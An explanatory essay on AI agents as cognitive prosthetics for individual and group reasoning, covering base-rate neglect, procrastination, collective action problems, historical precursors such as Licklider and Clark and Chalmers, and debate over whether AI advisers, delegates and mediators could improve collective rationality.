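# AI agents as cognitive prosthetics for individual and collective rationality

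## What a cognitive prosthetic is and which failures it is meant to repair

A cognitive prosthetic is a device or program that performs part of a mental task that its user does unreliably, while the user still sets the goal. With a pocket calculator, for example, a shopper decides what to add up and why, and the machine does the adding. Satellite navigation is another example, for anyone who tends to get lost. Psychologists call the use of such supports cognitive offloading. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note that people usually welcome the gain in reliability but worry that their own skills will suffer.

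Large language models, programs that learn to read and write ordinary language from enormous amounts of text, have widened the range of tasks for which someone might build a prosthetic. An agent here is a language model that can carry out a task for someone by taking a series of actions, such as searching, writing and negotiating. Researchers now propose agents for weighing evidence, keeping to a plan and reaching agreements. They hope agents could do for judgement and cooperation something like what the calculator did for arithmetic. How far the comparison holds depends first on what goes wrong with judgement and cooperation, which varies a good deal from case to case.

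### Errors of belief and errors of action

Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's own goals. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) call the second kind "practical" in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, their survey of how AI research adopted the idea of rationality from economics, philosophy and psychology. They conclude that no single definition serves every purpose. The two-way split is enough here because a person can fail at either kind while doing fine at the other.

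Suppose 1% of a population has a disease, and a test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 9% of people who don't. If a woman with no symptoms tests positive, the probability that she has the disease is about 9%, but many people, including some doctors, give an answer near 90%.

Counting heads is the easiest way to see it. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. The other 990 are healthy, and 9% of them, about 89 people, test positive too. That makes 98 positive results, of which 9 are real. In the notation of probability theory, this is Bayes' rule:

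P(disease | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.09

People get the answer wrong because they confuse the test's sensitivity, which is the chance of a positive result given the disease, with the chance of the disease given a positive result, which is what the patient needs to know. Calculating the second from the first requires the base rate, the share of people who have the disease, and people tend to leave it out. The same problem arises outside medicine, and the consultancy Deloitte warns designers of AI systems about false positives wherever an imperfect test or algorithm flags a rare event.

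Neglect of base rates is a bias, meaning an error that tends in the same direction each time and so does not average out. If a thousand patients each made a random arithmetic slip, their average answer might still be close to 9%, but if they all ignored how rare the disease is, the average would be as wrong as the individual answers. Because this error is predictable, someone designing an aid can plan for it.

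Now take a person who has no false beliefs and wants to finish a tax return that is due by Friday. It would take four hours on Monday, and each day of delay adds an hour because receipts go missing and the helpline gets busier. Suppose she counts unpleasant work today at full weight and unpleasant work on any later day at half, a simple version of what economists call present bias. On Monday she compares four hours now with five tomorrow, which feel like two and a half, so she waits. On Tuesday she compares five hours with six, which feel like three, and waits again. She keeps waiting until Friday, when the return takes eight hours. On Monday she would have much preferred finishing on Tuesday to finishing on Friday, because Friday's eight hours would have felt like four.

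Self-knowledge helps her less than one might expect. Even if she foresees Friday perfectly, on Wednesday she is still choosing between six hours now and eight later that feel like four. Her trouble is how the hours feel when she chooses, and better information about them doesn't change that. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Intelligent Cognitive Prostheses*, a research group's account of its programme, proposes to change the feeling by giving each action an immediate reward that matches its long-term value, so that the best choice in the long run also feels best now. Falk Lieder and colleagues have tried this on to-do lists.

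The economist Herbert Simon's classic explanation for such errors is bounded rationality. As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi summarise it, people lack the time, knowledge and computing power to find the best option, so they take the first one that meets a standard they have set. *Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about belief: limited time, memory and attention sometimes produce systematically biased inferences, which researchers can often model as a sensible use of scarce resources.

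Some shortcuts work well, which complicates the idea of repair. Tallying, or counting the reasons for and against without weighting them, does well in many settings, and a program that "corrected" every tallier would mostly waste their time. So a departure from the textbook formula is not necessarily a fault. A more useful standard is the endorsed decision, one the person would still approve of after reflection and with the relevant facts. The patient who sees the count of 1,000 people will usually abandon her 90% estimate, and the taxpayer regrets how she spent her week by Friday night without anyone's help. The standard is easy to apply in these two cases but harder in plenty of others, because people reflect for different lengths of time and reach different conclusions, and someone has to decide which facts are relevant.

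### Why groups of sensible people fail

Even if everyone in a group reasoned perfectly and acted on their plans without delay, the group could still do badly because of a collective action problem. In such a problem, each person does better by not contributing, but everyone does worse when nobody contributes. Economists study this with the public goods game.

Four people each hold 10 tokens. Each decides privately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among the four, no matter who gave. If player *i* gives *c* tokens and the four together give *C*, player *i* ends with

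10 − *c* + (2 × *C*) / 4

Each token given therefore costs its giver one token and brings half a token back, a net loss of one half. The other three players receive half a token each, so the group as a whole gains one. If all four give everything, the pot holds 40, doubles to 80, and everyone ends with 20. If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10. One player's payoffs look like this, when each of the others gives either everything or nothing:

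| Others who give all 10 | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from giving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 |

In every row, a player ends with 5 more tokens if she keeps hers than if she gives them, so a player who cares only about her own tokens does not need to guess what the others will do. If four such players each make no mistake, they end with 10 tokens apiece when they could have had 20.

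Unlike the patient's or the taxpayer's failure, this one doesn't come from a mistake that an aid could correct. Making every player a better reasoner would still leave the group at 10. It might even do some harm if one of them had been giving out of confusion and then stopped. Changing the available choices would help. Suppose the players can make binding pledges that take effect only if all four sign. A player who signs gets 20 if the others sign too and keeps her 10 if anyone refuses, so signing never leaves her worse off. Such a pledge is a commitment device, an arrangement that binds someone now to a later action they might otherwise abandon. But somebody still has to draft the pledge, find the other three players, hold the signatures and enforce the agreement. In real groups, these transaction costs are often high enough that nobody bothers.

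Real people care about fairness and reputation as well as tokens, so the table makes the problem look more hopeless than it is. Solving a collective action problem can also harm people outside the group. For example, four firms that would all profit from keeping prices high face such a problem because each gains by undercutting the rest, but their customers are better off if the firms never solve it.

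### Nudges, boosts and automation

A cognitive prosthetic is one of several ways to help people who make bad decisions, and the others have different strengths. The medical test example illustrates these differences fairly well.

A nudge changes the setting in which people make a choice. The clinic might book every patient with a positive result for a second test by default and leave her free to cancel. Deloitte describes the idea, which comes from the economist Richard Thaler's work on choice architecture, as arranging things so that people easily make the choices they would make with unlimited willpower and cognitive resources. A nudge takes little effort because the patient doesn't need to understand anything, but whoever designs it has to know in advance which option most people should choose.

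A boost, or training, changes the person's skill. The clinic could teach her to restate percentages as numbers of people out of 1,000, as above. She would then be able to use the method on her next test result, and perhaps on a news story about crime. Automation removes the person from the decision, and a system reads the result and decides whether to order the biopsy.

A program acting as a cognitive prosthetic takes the medical test's figures, asks the patient about her age and family history, and works out the chance that she is ill, which is the one step she does unreliably. It shows her the result, and she decides what to do.

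One way to tell a prosthetic from a boost is to see what the person can do without it. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always works with a navigation app. She has become very competent at getting around the city, but without the app her ability to find her way would be negligible. A driver who had memorised the streets would lose nothing. The paper also helps distinguish prosthetics from automation. It discusses "AI-extenders", devices that are not autonomous on their own but form an autonomous system together with a person. A delivery robot, by contrast, is autonomous by itself. In one of the paper's invented cases, a young athlete with ADHD wears a smartwatch that detects the bodily signs of an oncoming anxiety attack, buzzes, and reminds him of a calming routine. He still has to calm himself down, which he already wanted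 to do.

These distinctions blur in practice, more so for agents than for watches. A navigation app that favours certain roads without telling the user is partly a nudge. In *Cognitive Assemblages*, Grumbach (2026) objects to the word "prosthesis" for modern algorithms. He argues that search engines, recommendation systems and language models filter what people perceive and anticipate what they intend, so that people and algorithms shape one another. He is plainly right about recommendation feeds, where the operator chose what to maximise and the user did not. The objection is weaker for a program that follows its user's instructions, but it still has some force, because whoever frames the options can change the goal without anyone noticing. The condition that the user keeps the goal therefore has to be checked for each system.

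### Adviser, delegate and mediator

An AI system could act as a cognitive prosthetic in three roles, which differ in whom it serves and who takes the final step.

An adviser informs, questions or warns a person, who then decides. The program that works out the patient's 9% and one that asks an investor what would change her mind are both advisers. Advisers are suited to correcting errors of belief. They do less for the taxpayer, because she already knows what an adviser would tell her.

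A delegate acts for one person, under that person's instructions. It could sort the receipts and fill in the return on Monday, so that the taxpayer only has to spend ten minutes checking it and then sign. In the public goods game, it could find the other players, or their delegates, and offer a conditional pledge on her behalf. Delegates come closest to automation, but they are still prosthetics because she gives the instructions and can change them. They also face the same collective action problem as the people they act for. Four delegates, each maximising one player's tokens, will keep all 40 unless they have some way to bind themselves.

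A mediator serves several parties at once and favours none. It could hold the four pledges and release them only when all have signed. It could also help with a failure of belief specific to groups, in which each member holds part of the evidence and nobody puts the parts together. The four players have to trust a mediator in a way they need not trust each other's delegates, because a mediator that secretly favoured one player could badly harm the other three.

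One language model can fill all of these roles, sometimes in a single conversation, which is convenient but also causes confusion about whose interests it serves.

### The idea before language models

The proposal to share thinking with machines in this way is about as old as interactive computing. In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours converting the data before he could make the comparison, which took a few seconds. He admitted that his choice of which problems to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical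 work was feasible.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, based a division of labour on this. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He knew he was a sample of one, but the division is still the core of the prosthetic idea. He also wanted the computer to serve as a "statistical-inference, decision-theory, or game-theory machine" that would evaluate suggested courses of action, which is close to an adviser on base rates. He expected the partnership to be temporary, and was willing to concede that machines alone would one day do most of the thinking. He thought that was perhaps 15 years away, but wrote that the figure "may be 10 or 500".

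Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined the programme more broadly. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), augmentation meant raising a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their own needs, and solve it. He imagined an architect at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches a building into a hillside, and the clerk works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Missing that would not make the architect irrational, and Engelbart wanted more to extend people's abilities than to repair their failures. He aimed to improve the whole system of a trained person working with artifacts, language and methods, rather than the machine, so he did not separate prosthetics from boosts as later writers do.

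The term "cognitive prosthesis" spread in AI through Kenneth Ford and his colleagues at a research institute in Pensacola, Florida. Their best-documented example is OZ, a cockpit display that merges the readings of six or more gauges into a single picture, which the pilot can take in partly through peripheral vision. *Mind-Expanding Machines*, a *Science News* article by Bower from about 2003, reports that 27 military flight instructors trained on OZ for several hours and then held altitude, heading and airspeed better with it than with standard gauges. The display's own developers ran the test, using desktop simulators rather than real aircraft. OZ is still a clear example of a device that takes over one step, combining separate readings, and leaves the flying to the pilot.

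Ford's group was less settled about what a prosthesis is for. Ford told Bower that it magnifies human strengths rather than correcting presumed deficiencies, so it is more like binoculars than eyeglasses. About twelve years later, *Cognitive Orthoses* (Ford, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) used eyeglasses as its main example and changed the term to "orthosis". It uses "orthosis" for an aid that corrects or amplifies a capability a person has, and "prosthesis" for one that replaces a missing capability. By that standard most aids in this field are orthoses, since nearly everyone can reason about probability to some degree, but the looser term "prosthesis" has remained in use.

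Their more useful contribution is fit, which they think determines an aid's performance more than any other single characteristic. Some aids fit nearly everyone because the limitation they address is nearly universal, while others need fitting to the individual. An aid for base-rate neglect seems to be the first kind, but one for procrastination probably needs fitting, since people differ so much in which tasks they put off and what gets them started.

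In 1998, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* that an aid could become part of the mind itself. Their first example was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape fits, so pressing it is part of their thinking. On their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside.

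The famous case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. His notebook, Clark and Chalmers say, plays the role that memory plays for other people, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They name the features that make this plausible. Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, and he accepts what he finds there automatically. (A fourth feature, that he consciously endorsed the entry when he wrote it down, they leave open to dispute.)

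For someone designing an aid, the conditions matter much more than whether the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind, and the third condition, automatic acceptance, matters most. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down the wrong street, 51st, and so walks there. An aid that its user accepts automatically is quick and effortless to use, but the user accepts its errors just as easily. Unlike Otto, who wrote his own entries, the user of a language model did not write its output.

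### What language models add

Licklider named several obstacles, three of which explain why the idea has come back. Computers of his day could solve only problems that someone had formulated in advance, and the whole process stopped if a case arose that the programmer had not foreseen. People also had to address the machine in its own terms, spelling out each step, whereas they could simply give another person a goal. Finally, a computer was too expensive to sit idle while one person thought.

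Language models have largely removed the language barrier between people and computers. As Collins and colleagues observe, people no longer need to write code to work closely with one. The patient can type in the sentence from her letter and ask what it means.

Language models can also handle problems that nobody has structured beforehand, which is probably the bigger change. The main obstacle with base rates is recognising the problem, since any calculator can do the arithmetic. A worried person reading her test result does not see that it poses a base-rate problem. A language model can recognise the problem from her description, ask for the missing figure and do the sum. OZ took about a decade of specialist work and helps with one activity, whereas a general model can help with a test result, a tax return and a quarrel about a shared driveway in one afternoon. An agent can also act on the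 result, by filling in the form or writing to the neighbours.

Collins and colleagues say that an AI "thought partner" should understand its user's goals, false beliefs and limits, behave in ways the user can follow, and share an accurate picture of the world with the user. In 2024 they doubted that training ever larger models on human text would produce these qualities, and argued for building explicit models of the user and the task. Clark is more relaxed. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems from whatever is available. He may be right, but language models, unlike notebooks and slide rules, can have biases of their own. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point to experiments in which language models appear irrational, and note that systems that learn from human data tend to pick up human biases. A prosthetic is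 of little use for correcting a bias it shares with its user.

An extra question to an AI agent costs almost nothing, which makes help with small problems affordable for the first time. People who could pay have always had help with these failures from statisticians, secretaries, lawyers and professional mediators. But most errors of judgement are small, and most collective action problems involve a few people and a modest sum. No one hires a statistician to interpret a single test result, or a lawyer to draw up a conditional contract among four neighbours with a blocked drain.

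## The argument that AI agents could repair these failures

Cheap help with small problems is the least controversial part of the case for AI agents as cognitive prosthetics. In its boldest form, the same case ends with humanity avoiding disasters that it would otherwise bring on itself. The people who make it have mostly done so since 2025, in short essays and research notes that each cover a part. Put together, the argument has five premises:

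1. People and groups fall short of standards that they themselves accept, and this costs them a great deal.
2. Much of the shortfall comes from a scarcity of attention, information, patience, trust or means of commitment.
3. AI agents can supply these things cheaply, without making the same errors.
4. People will adopt the agents, use them well and keep authority over the decisions.
5. The gains add up across society and outweigh the harm from misuse.

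Someone could accept the first three and still doubt that anyone will adopt the agents, or accept all four and still expect tyrants to gain as much as everybody else.

### A modest claim and a much stronger one

The first two premises come most directly from *Design Sketches* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes a persistent gap between how well people could decide and how well they do, and gives three causes: learning takes effort, so people know less than they could; finding out what is going on around them takes time and money; and under pressure they make choices that don't reflect what they value. For example, people often sign contracts without reading the fine print. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) extends the case to groups, with tools that trace where a claim came from or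 let people trust agreements that nobody can yet enforce. It acknowledges that deep disagreements about values would remain and that the challenges might still be too hard.

Oly Sourbut, who works on such tools, calls the approach a "middle ground" between the old method of training people to reason better, more or less one at a time, and genetic engineering and brain implants, which he thinks probably won't arrive soon enough. He proposes first asking which human reasoning activities are working poorly, then building software from existing parts to fix one shortcoming after another.

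Both versions could be true even if the benefits were fairly small. In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* (2025), Raymond Douglas claims far more. He reasons that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it anyway, they will have failed to act collectively, steer their institutions or work out what is true. He infers that humanity could largely eliminate the existential risks it creates if it passed some threshold of competence in these areas, though that threshold may be high. More advanced AI would increase the danger but also provide the means to reach the threshold. He suggests that work on reaching it might deserve priority over technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

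One reader of the essay doubted that any such threshold exists, because there is always room to get better at these things. Douglas agreed, and restated the goal as a tipping point past which a society can keep solving problems as they come up. This claim is weaker and more plausible. The first step also drew the objection that people might destroy themselves because they didn't understand some piece of science in time, or were too slow to listen to the few who did. Counting these failures as "general epistemics" makes the claim nearly true by definition, and it then offers little guidance about what to build. Douglas conceded that he had skipped over a lot here.

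A harder difficulty on his own list is that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from AI in exchange for medical advances that might save their families. They may not have made any mistake, so an aid to reasoning may have nothing to correct. He also notes that dictatorship is the easy way to make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself, and that the tricky part is keeping that society good.

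The modest claim, that some decisions would improve, needs the first four premises to hold only for some people some of the time. The example of the patient with the positive test result might be enough to support it. The strong claim needs them to hold for heads of government and of AI companies, on questions without precedent, before the dangers arrive. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* is an October 2025 talk by the chief executive of Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for reading scientific literature. It distinguishes projects that raise the floor, by improving reasoning across society, from projects that raise the ceiling, by helping people understand things better than anyone does now. Success at raising the floor is rather weak evidence about raising the ceiling. The talk also argues that people's ability to understand and steer the world has to grow faster than their ability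 to disrupt it.

### Whether people's errors are real and costly

Psychologists have disputed Premise 1 for decades, although it looks like the safest of the five. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the heuristics-and-biases programme. They compared people's judgements with logic, probability theory and expected utility theory (the rule that one should choose the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome), and treated systematic departures as flaws in the mind. If they were right, researchers have already found most of what needs repair, since Wikipedia lists about 175 biases.

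The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been among their most persistent critics. He proposes judging a way of thinking by how well it works in the environment where people use it, whether or not it obeys the axioms of logic. This alternative, called ecological rationality, goes back to Herbert Simon. In *The rationality wars*, his personal history of the dispute, Gigerenzer (2024) insists that the two sides disagree about what counts as good reasoning, rather than about how often people err.

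The best-known example concerns a woman called Linda. Participants read a description that suggests she is a feminist, and most of them judge "bank teller and feminist" more probable than "bank teller". This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer replies that "probable", said of a single person, can simply mean plausible. If researchers ask instead how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error largely disappears. His group found something similar for base rates. In the original experiment, participants neglected the proportions when they read that a personality sketch came at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The researchers had in fact made the sketch up. When Gigerenzer's group let people draw from a real urn, they mostly took the proportions into account.

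Other errors are real but easy to correct. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, reports a study in which 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. After they learned to turn the percentages into counts of people, 87% could. A two-hour course raised college students' scores from 10% to 90%, and the scores were still at 90% three months later. These results weaken the case for an aid for base-rate neglect, since it has to do better than a short course. It probably still can, because most people will never take the course, and those who do must notice when a problem calls for what they learned.

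The argument also depends on the errors being harmful. The classic reason for thinking they are is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap until she is back where she started, with less money and willing to repeat the cycle. Gigerenzer reports that he and two colleagues searched over 100 published studies of such circular preferences and did not find one that demonstrated a person being exploited in this way. They also looked at hundreds of studies of other biases and found little or no evidence that these were associated with lower income, worse health or shorter lives. He rightly cautions that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none. Most of those studies recorded answers to laboratory puzzles and did not collect data on participants' finances.

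In *We are all behavioral, more or less*, Stango and Zinman (2019) tested 845 American consumers for 17 possible biases, and tested them again about three years later. The typical consumer showed ten. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of biases was associated with an objective financial condition 22 to 30% worse, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive skills, patience, demographics and other factors. That is about the difference between being in the third-lowest tenth of incomes and being in the lowest.

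The link came more from biases that have little to do with mathematics, such as limited attention and memory, than from statistical fallacies and misjudged compound growth. If this is right, an aid that reminds people of a bill may help them more than one that applies Bayes' rule, which fits premise 2's emphasis on scarce attention. But the link is a correlation, and money trouble could itself make people distracted and short-sighted. The repeated testing reduces that worry, but only an experiment could remove it.

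In *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) asked 360 adults in Pittsburgh which of 41 bad things, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, had happened to them in the past ten years. They compared the answers with scores on six laboratory tasks. The better-scoring half reported 33 of the 41 less often, but unexpectedly reported large credit card debts and getting lost while driving more often. The differences shrank but mostly remained after the researchers adjusted for age and social status. Self-reports from one city are limited evidence, but the pattern would be surprising if the laboratory tasks measured nothing of practical importance.

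So the premise holds in a narrower form than its supporters sometimes assume. Some errors probably do people serious harm by their own standards, but a list of biases is a poor guide to what needs repair because it mixes harmful errors with harmless ones and with answers that were never wrong.

Another weakness of premise 2 is that many bad outcomes aren't caused by how individuals think. After the 2008 financial crisis, Deutsche Bank's research arm published an article suggesting 17 cognitive biases as causes. Gigerenzer points out that the bank later agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its own conduct and lending. He makes the same point about organ donation. Countries that count everyone as a donor unless they opt out have more potential donors, but a comparison of 17 such countries with 18 opt-in countries found no difference in actual donations. Spain's rate rose substantially after the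 government paid hospitals properly, organised a transplant network and trained staff to talk with bereaved families. When the problem is an institution or its incentives, better decisions by individuals may change very little.

### Shortcuts and the price of thinking

There is a middle position between calling a shortcut a flaw and calling it clever. Resource rationality, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define it, means making the best use of limited time and brainpower. Out of all the mental procedures *h* that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one maximises

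E[*u*(result of *h*)] − E[cost of running *h*]

where E stands for the expected, or average, value and *u* for how good the result is for that person. The cost includes whatever else she could have done with the time and attention.

Suppose a woman could lower her electricity bill by changing supplier. Comparing every tariff would take five hours and save her $90 a year on average. Taking the first tariff that clearly beats her current one would take half an hour and save $60. If she values an hour at $10, the full comparison is worth $90 − $50 = $40 in the first year and the shortcut is worth $60 − $5 = $55. She is therefore right to take the shortcut, even though it lowers her bill by $30 less.

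Lieder and Griffiths use this approach to explain several well-known biases, including anchoring, in which people's numerical estimates stay too close to their first guess. On their account, people adjust the guess step by step and stop when another step would take more time than the extra accuracy is worth, so the final estimate is biased towards the starting point. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time. In some simple visual judgements, people gathered more evidence than they should have, contrary to the common complaint that people decide too quickly.

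I think people can benefit from an aid even if they already think about as well as their time and mental effort allow. The best way to think through a problem depends on how much time and effort thinking takes, so when an aid reduces these, the best way changes too.

If an agent compares every tariff and the woman spends ten minutes on it, the thorough method is worth about $88, and her old shortcut now wastes money. A bias can therefore be sensible and still worth removing. But if she can't trust the agent and needs four hours to check its work, the thorough method is worth $50, and she should go back to the shortcut.

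Lieder and Griffiths describe resource rationality as a tool for building models of the mind, not a new standard for marking people's judgements right or wrong. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. A modeller can make almost any behaviour look sensible by choosing suitable assumptions about how much time and mental effort thinking takes, so the claim that a given shortcut is efficient needs independent evidence.

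### Whether "endorsed on reflection" is a usable standard

Because the textbook norms are in dispute, the argument depends heavily on the standard of the endorsed decision. A clear advantage of this standard is that people can use it without first settling the rationality wars. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the axioms behind modern expected utility theory, and his own intuitions violated them. An aid built around endorsement would have shown him the conflict and let him decide whether to give up the axioms or his intuitions, while one built to enforce the axioms would have corrected him whether he liked it or not.

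Measuring endorsement is harder. Forethought considers a news feed that recommends what people will be glad to have read, instead of what keeps them scrolling. The system would ask readers for ratings a few days later and occasionally interview them at greater length. But people may not know what they want from their reading, or may misremember what was useful. A good system also needs plenty of data about long-term preferences, and it may take a good system to collect that data.

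Judgments made in hindsight also depend partly on luck. A man who declines flood insurance on a hilltop will regret it if a freak storm ruins his cellar, even though he chose sensibly. Some outcomes that look bad are the best available, as Parker and colleagues say of divorce after a bad marriage. The AI adviser may also influence how users look back on their decisions, so a persuasive one could make them approve of their decisions more without improving them.

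The standard seems usable where regret is quick and most people would share it, as with an angry email or a missed deadline. It works better if someone other than the aid's maker asks people, after a delay, whether they endorse their decisions, and also asks people who decided without help. But some choices, such as moving to another country, change what a person cares about. The same person might endorse moving after reflecting for two years in the new country, or staying after two years at home. Forethought admits that people can also endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but leans towards the view that better decisions by people's own lights are still better overall.

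### Better reasoners and worse groups

An aid that improves each person's reasoning does not necessarily improve the group's. Philosophers use the term "independence thesis" for the general claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks prove versions of both halves in a mathematical model of research.

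In one reading of the model, doctors are looking for the best treatment for a disease. Each doctor treats one patient after another and sees her own results and those of colleagues she is in touch with. Her method succeeds if her chance of choosing the best treatment approaches certainty over time. She has to experiment, because a good treatment can fail by chance on the first few patients, but she has to do so less and less, or she will keep giving inferior treatments forever.

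Suppose a doctor picks a treatment at random for her *n*th patient with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise gives the one that has done best so far. Among her first 1,000 patients, she makes about seven and a half random picks on average. The expected number of random picks, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so she never stops trying treatments at random, and working alone she ends up with the best one.

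When three such doctors share their results, each sees three times as much evidence as before, so each reasonably cuts back on her own experiments. In one version of the method, the probability of a random pick drops to 1/*n*³. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is only about 1.2, so after her first patient, each doctor can expect to make about 0.2 more random picks in her whole career. If the best treatment does badly by chance early on, all three may abandon it for good, even though each is using a method that works well for a doctor working alone.

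For the reverse case, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues imagine doctors who each have a favourite treatment. Each doctor gives her favourite with probability 1/*n* and otherwise gives the treatment that has done best so far. Alone, she can easily get stuck on a poor treatment. But if every treatment is at least one doctor's favourite, the best one gets tested enough, and its results spread from that doctor's colleagues through the network.

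The divergence has a limit, because if each doctor's method finds the best treatment no matter what her colleagues do, a group of such doctors succeeds too. The model is also idealised, with a fixed network and an unlimited supply of patients. It still suggests a risk for designers of AI advisers. An adviser that recommended to every doctor the treatment that had done best so far would help most patients this year, but it would leave no doctors championing the other treatments.

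Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one, but they think the two cases should be treated differently. The first is common. Male elk, for example, have evolved ever larger antlers because each one needs to beat its rivals, although the whole herd would escape predators more easily if all the antlers were half the size. Claims that a group succeeds because its members are irrational deserve suspicion, since it would be quite a coincidence if people's mistakes kept benefiting everyone.

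Their main example is the information cascade, in which people act one after another and see what others did but not why. Suppose diners are choosing between two restaurants, and each has private evidence that points to the better one two times out of three. The first diner follows her evidence, and so does the second, even if it conflicts with the first diner's choice. If both choose the same place, the third diner has two clues in its favor and at most one against, so she joins them regardless of her own evidence, and so does everyone after her. The first two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they split, the next pair starts afresh. The diners therefore settle on the worse restaurant one time in five, while 100 diners who pooled their evidence would almost never get it wrong.

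In real life and in experiments, many people refuse to follow the crowd, which gives everyone else fresh evidence. They are usually considered irrational, though good for the group. Rich and Liu suggest treating them as cooperators in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-person version of a collective action problem, and looking for reasons why cooperating might benefit them. Under either explanation, the AI's role matters more here than how well it reasons. An adviser that reasoned flawlessly for each diner would recommend joining the queue and make the cascade worse, while a mediator that collected the diners' private evidence would end it.

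### From better decisions to a better society

Gains can add up only if Premise 4 holds, which its supporters admit is difficult. Forethought expects that many people won't care enough to look for these tools, and that those who would gain most from help with reflection may be the least willing to try it. A program that interrupts people before they make mistakes has to be very reliable or they will switch it off. Relying on the tools too much is also a danger, since people who hand over their decisions entirely give up the authority they were meant to keep. Elicit's chief executive thinks getting people to adopt the tools might be the most important work.

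Widespread adoption would not guarantee a good result. One reader of Douglas's essay argued that someone in 1980 who heard about both the internet and the language models of 2025 would have expected the internet to do more for coordination and sensible decisions. The internet made some things better and others worse, so, in this reader's view, people who try to steer AI towards good uses should perhaps expect about as much success as internet activists had.

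Another reader, who had been online since the early 1990s, instead remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative, a place where reputation mattered. In this reader's account, the technology was fine until companies began to measure engagement, found that rage increased it, and optimised for engagement. This offers little reassurance about AI, because the companies that build it also face commercial pressures.

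Douglas expects current models to make things both better and worse by default. He still sees some advantages over the internet, because the problems are more pressing, a few companies control the technology, and much depends on informing a fairly small number of powerful people. He thinks the head of an AI company worries more about causing extinction than the head of a social media company worries about making the world a bit worse. But the few companies that can steer the technology towards the public good can also steer it towards their own interests. The comparison with the internet barely weakens the modest claim, because the internet did improve many individual decisions. It does give strong reason not to assume that such improvements add up to greater collective rationality.

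Another doubt is that AI could improve much more slowly at the judgement the strong claim depends on than at building things and persuading people. AI has improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly and developers can train a model on the result. Unfortunately, attempts at persuasion also get quick feedback. The results of a national industrial strategy, however, may take twenty years to become clear, if they ever do, and philosophers still disagree about questions that Plato raised. Forethought reports a milder form of the problem, finding that language models give good standard advice in standard situations but do worse as more depends on the details.

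The best reply is that much of what people call wisdom is clerical work, such as tracing a claim to its source, collecting the arguments on both sides and checking whether a cited study found what people say it found. Elicit gives the example of a think tank that wants to know what will happen in Kenya. It has to consider the evidence on a long list of social, economic and technological factors, and people run out of time long before they finish the list. This reply works well for research but much less well for the final judgement about what the factors together imply.

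Better coordination could also make conflict worse. A third reader of Douglas's essay asked what would stop the tools from producing a few well-organised factions, each internally peaceful and mostly well informed but wrong about something crucial, and all in bitter conflict with one another. The elk example suggests that solving a collective action problem within a group can move the problem up a level, to a contest between groups that are now better equipped for it. The best organised group may also be a cartel, which is why Sourbut wants designers to prefer tools that help good uses more than bad ones.

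Part of the answer is to build tools that work across factions. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, favours notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Forethought proposes neutral systems that could take confidential information from each side and find a bargain without revealing that information to the other. Such systems would give opponents a way to make a deal, but both sides would still have to want one, and a faction that expects to win has little reason to take part.

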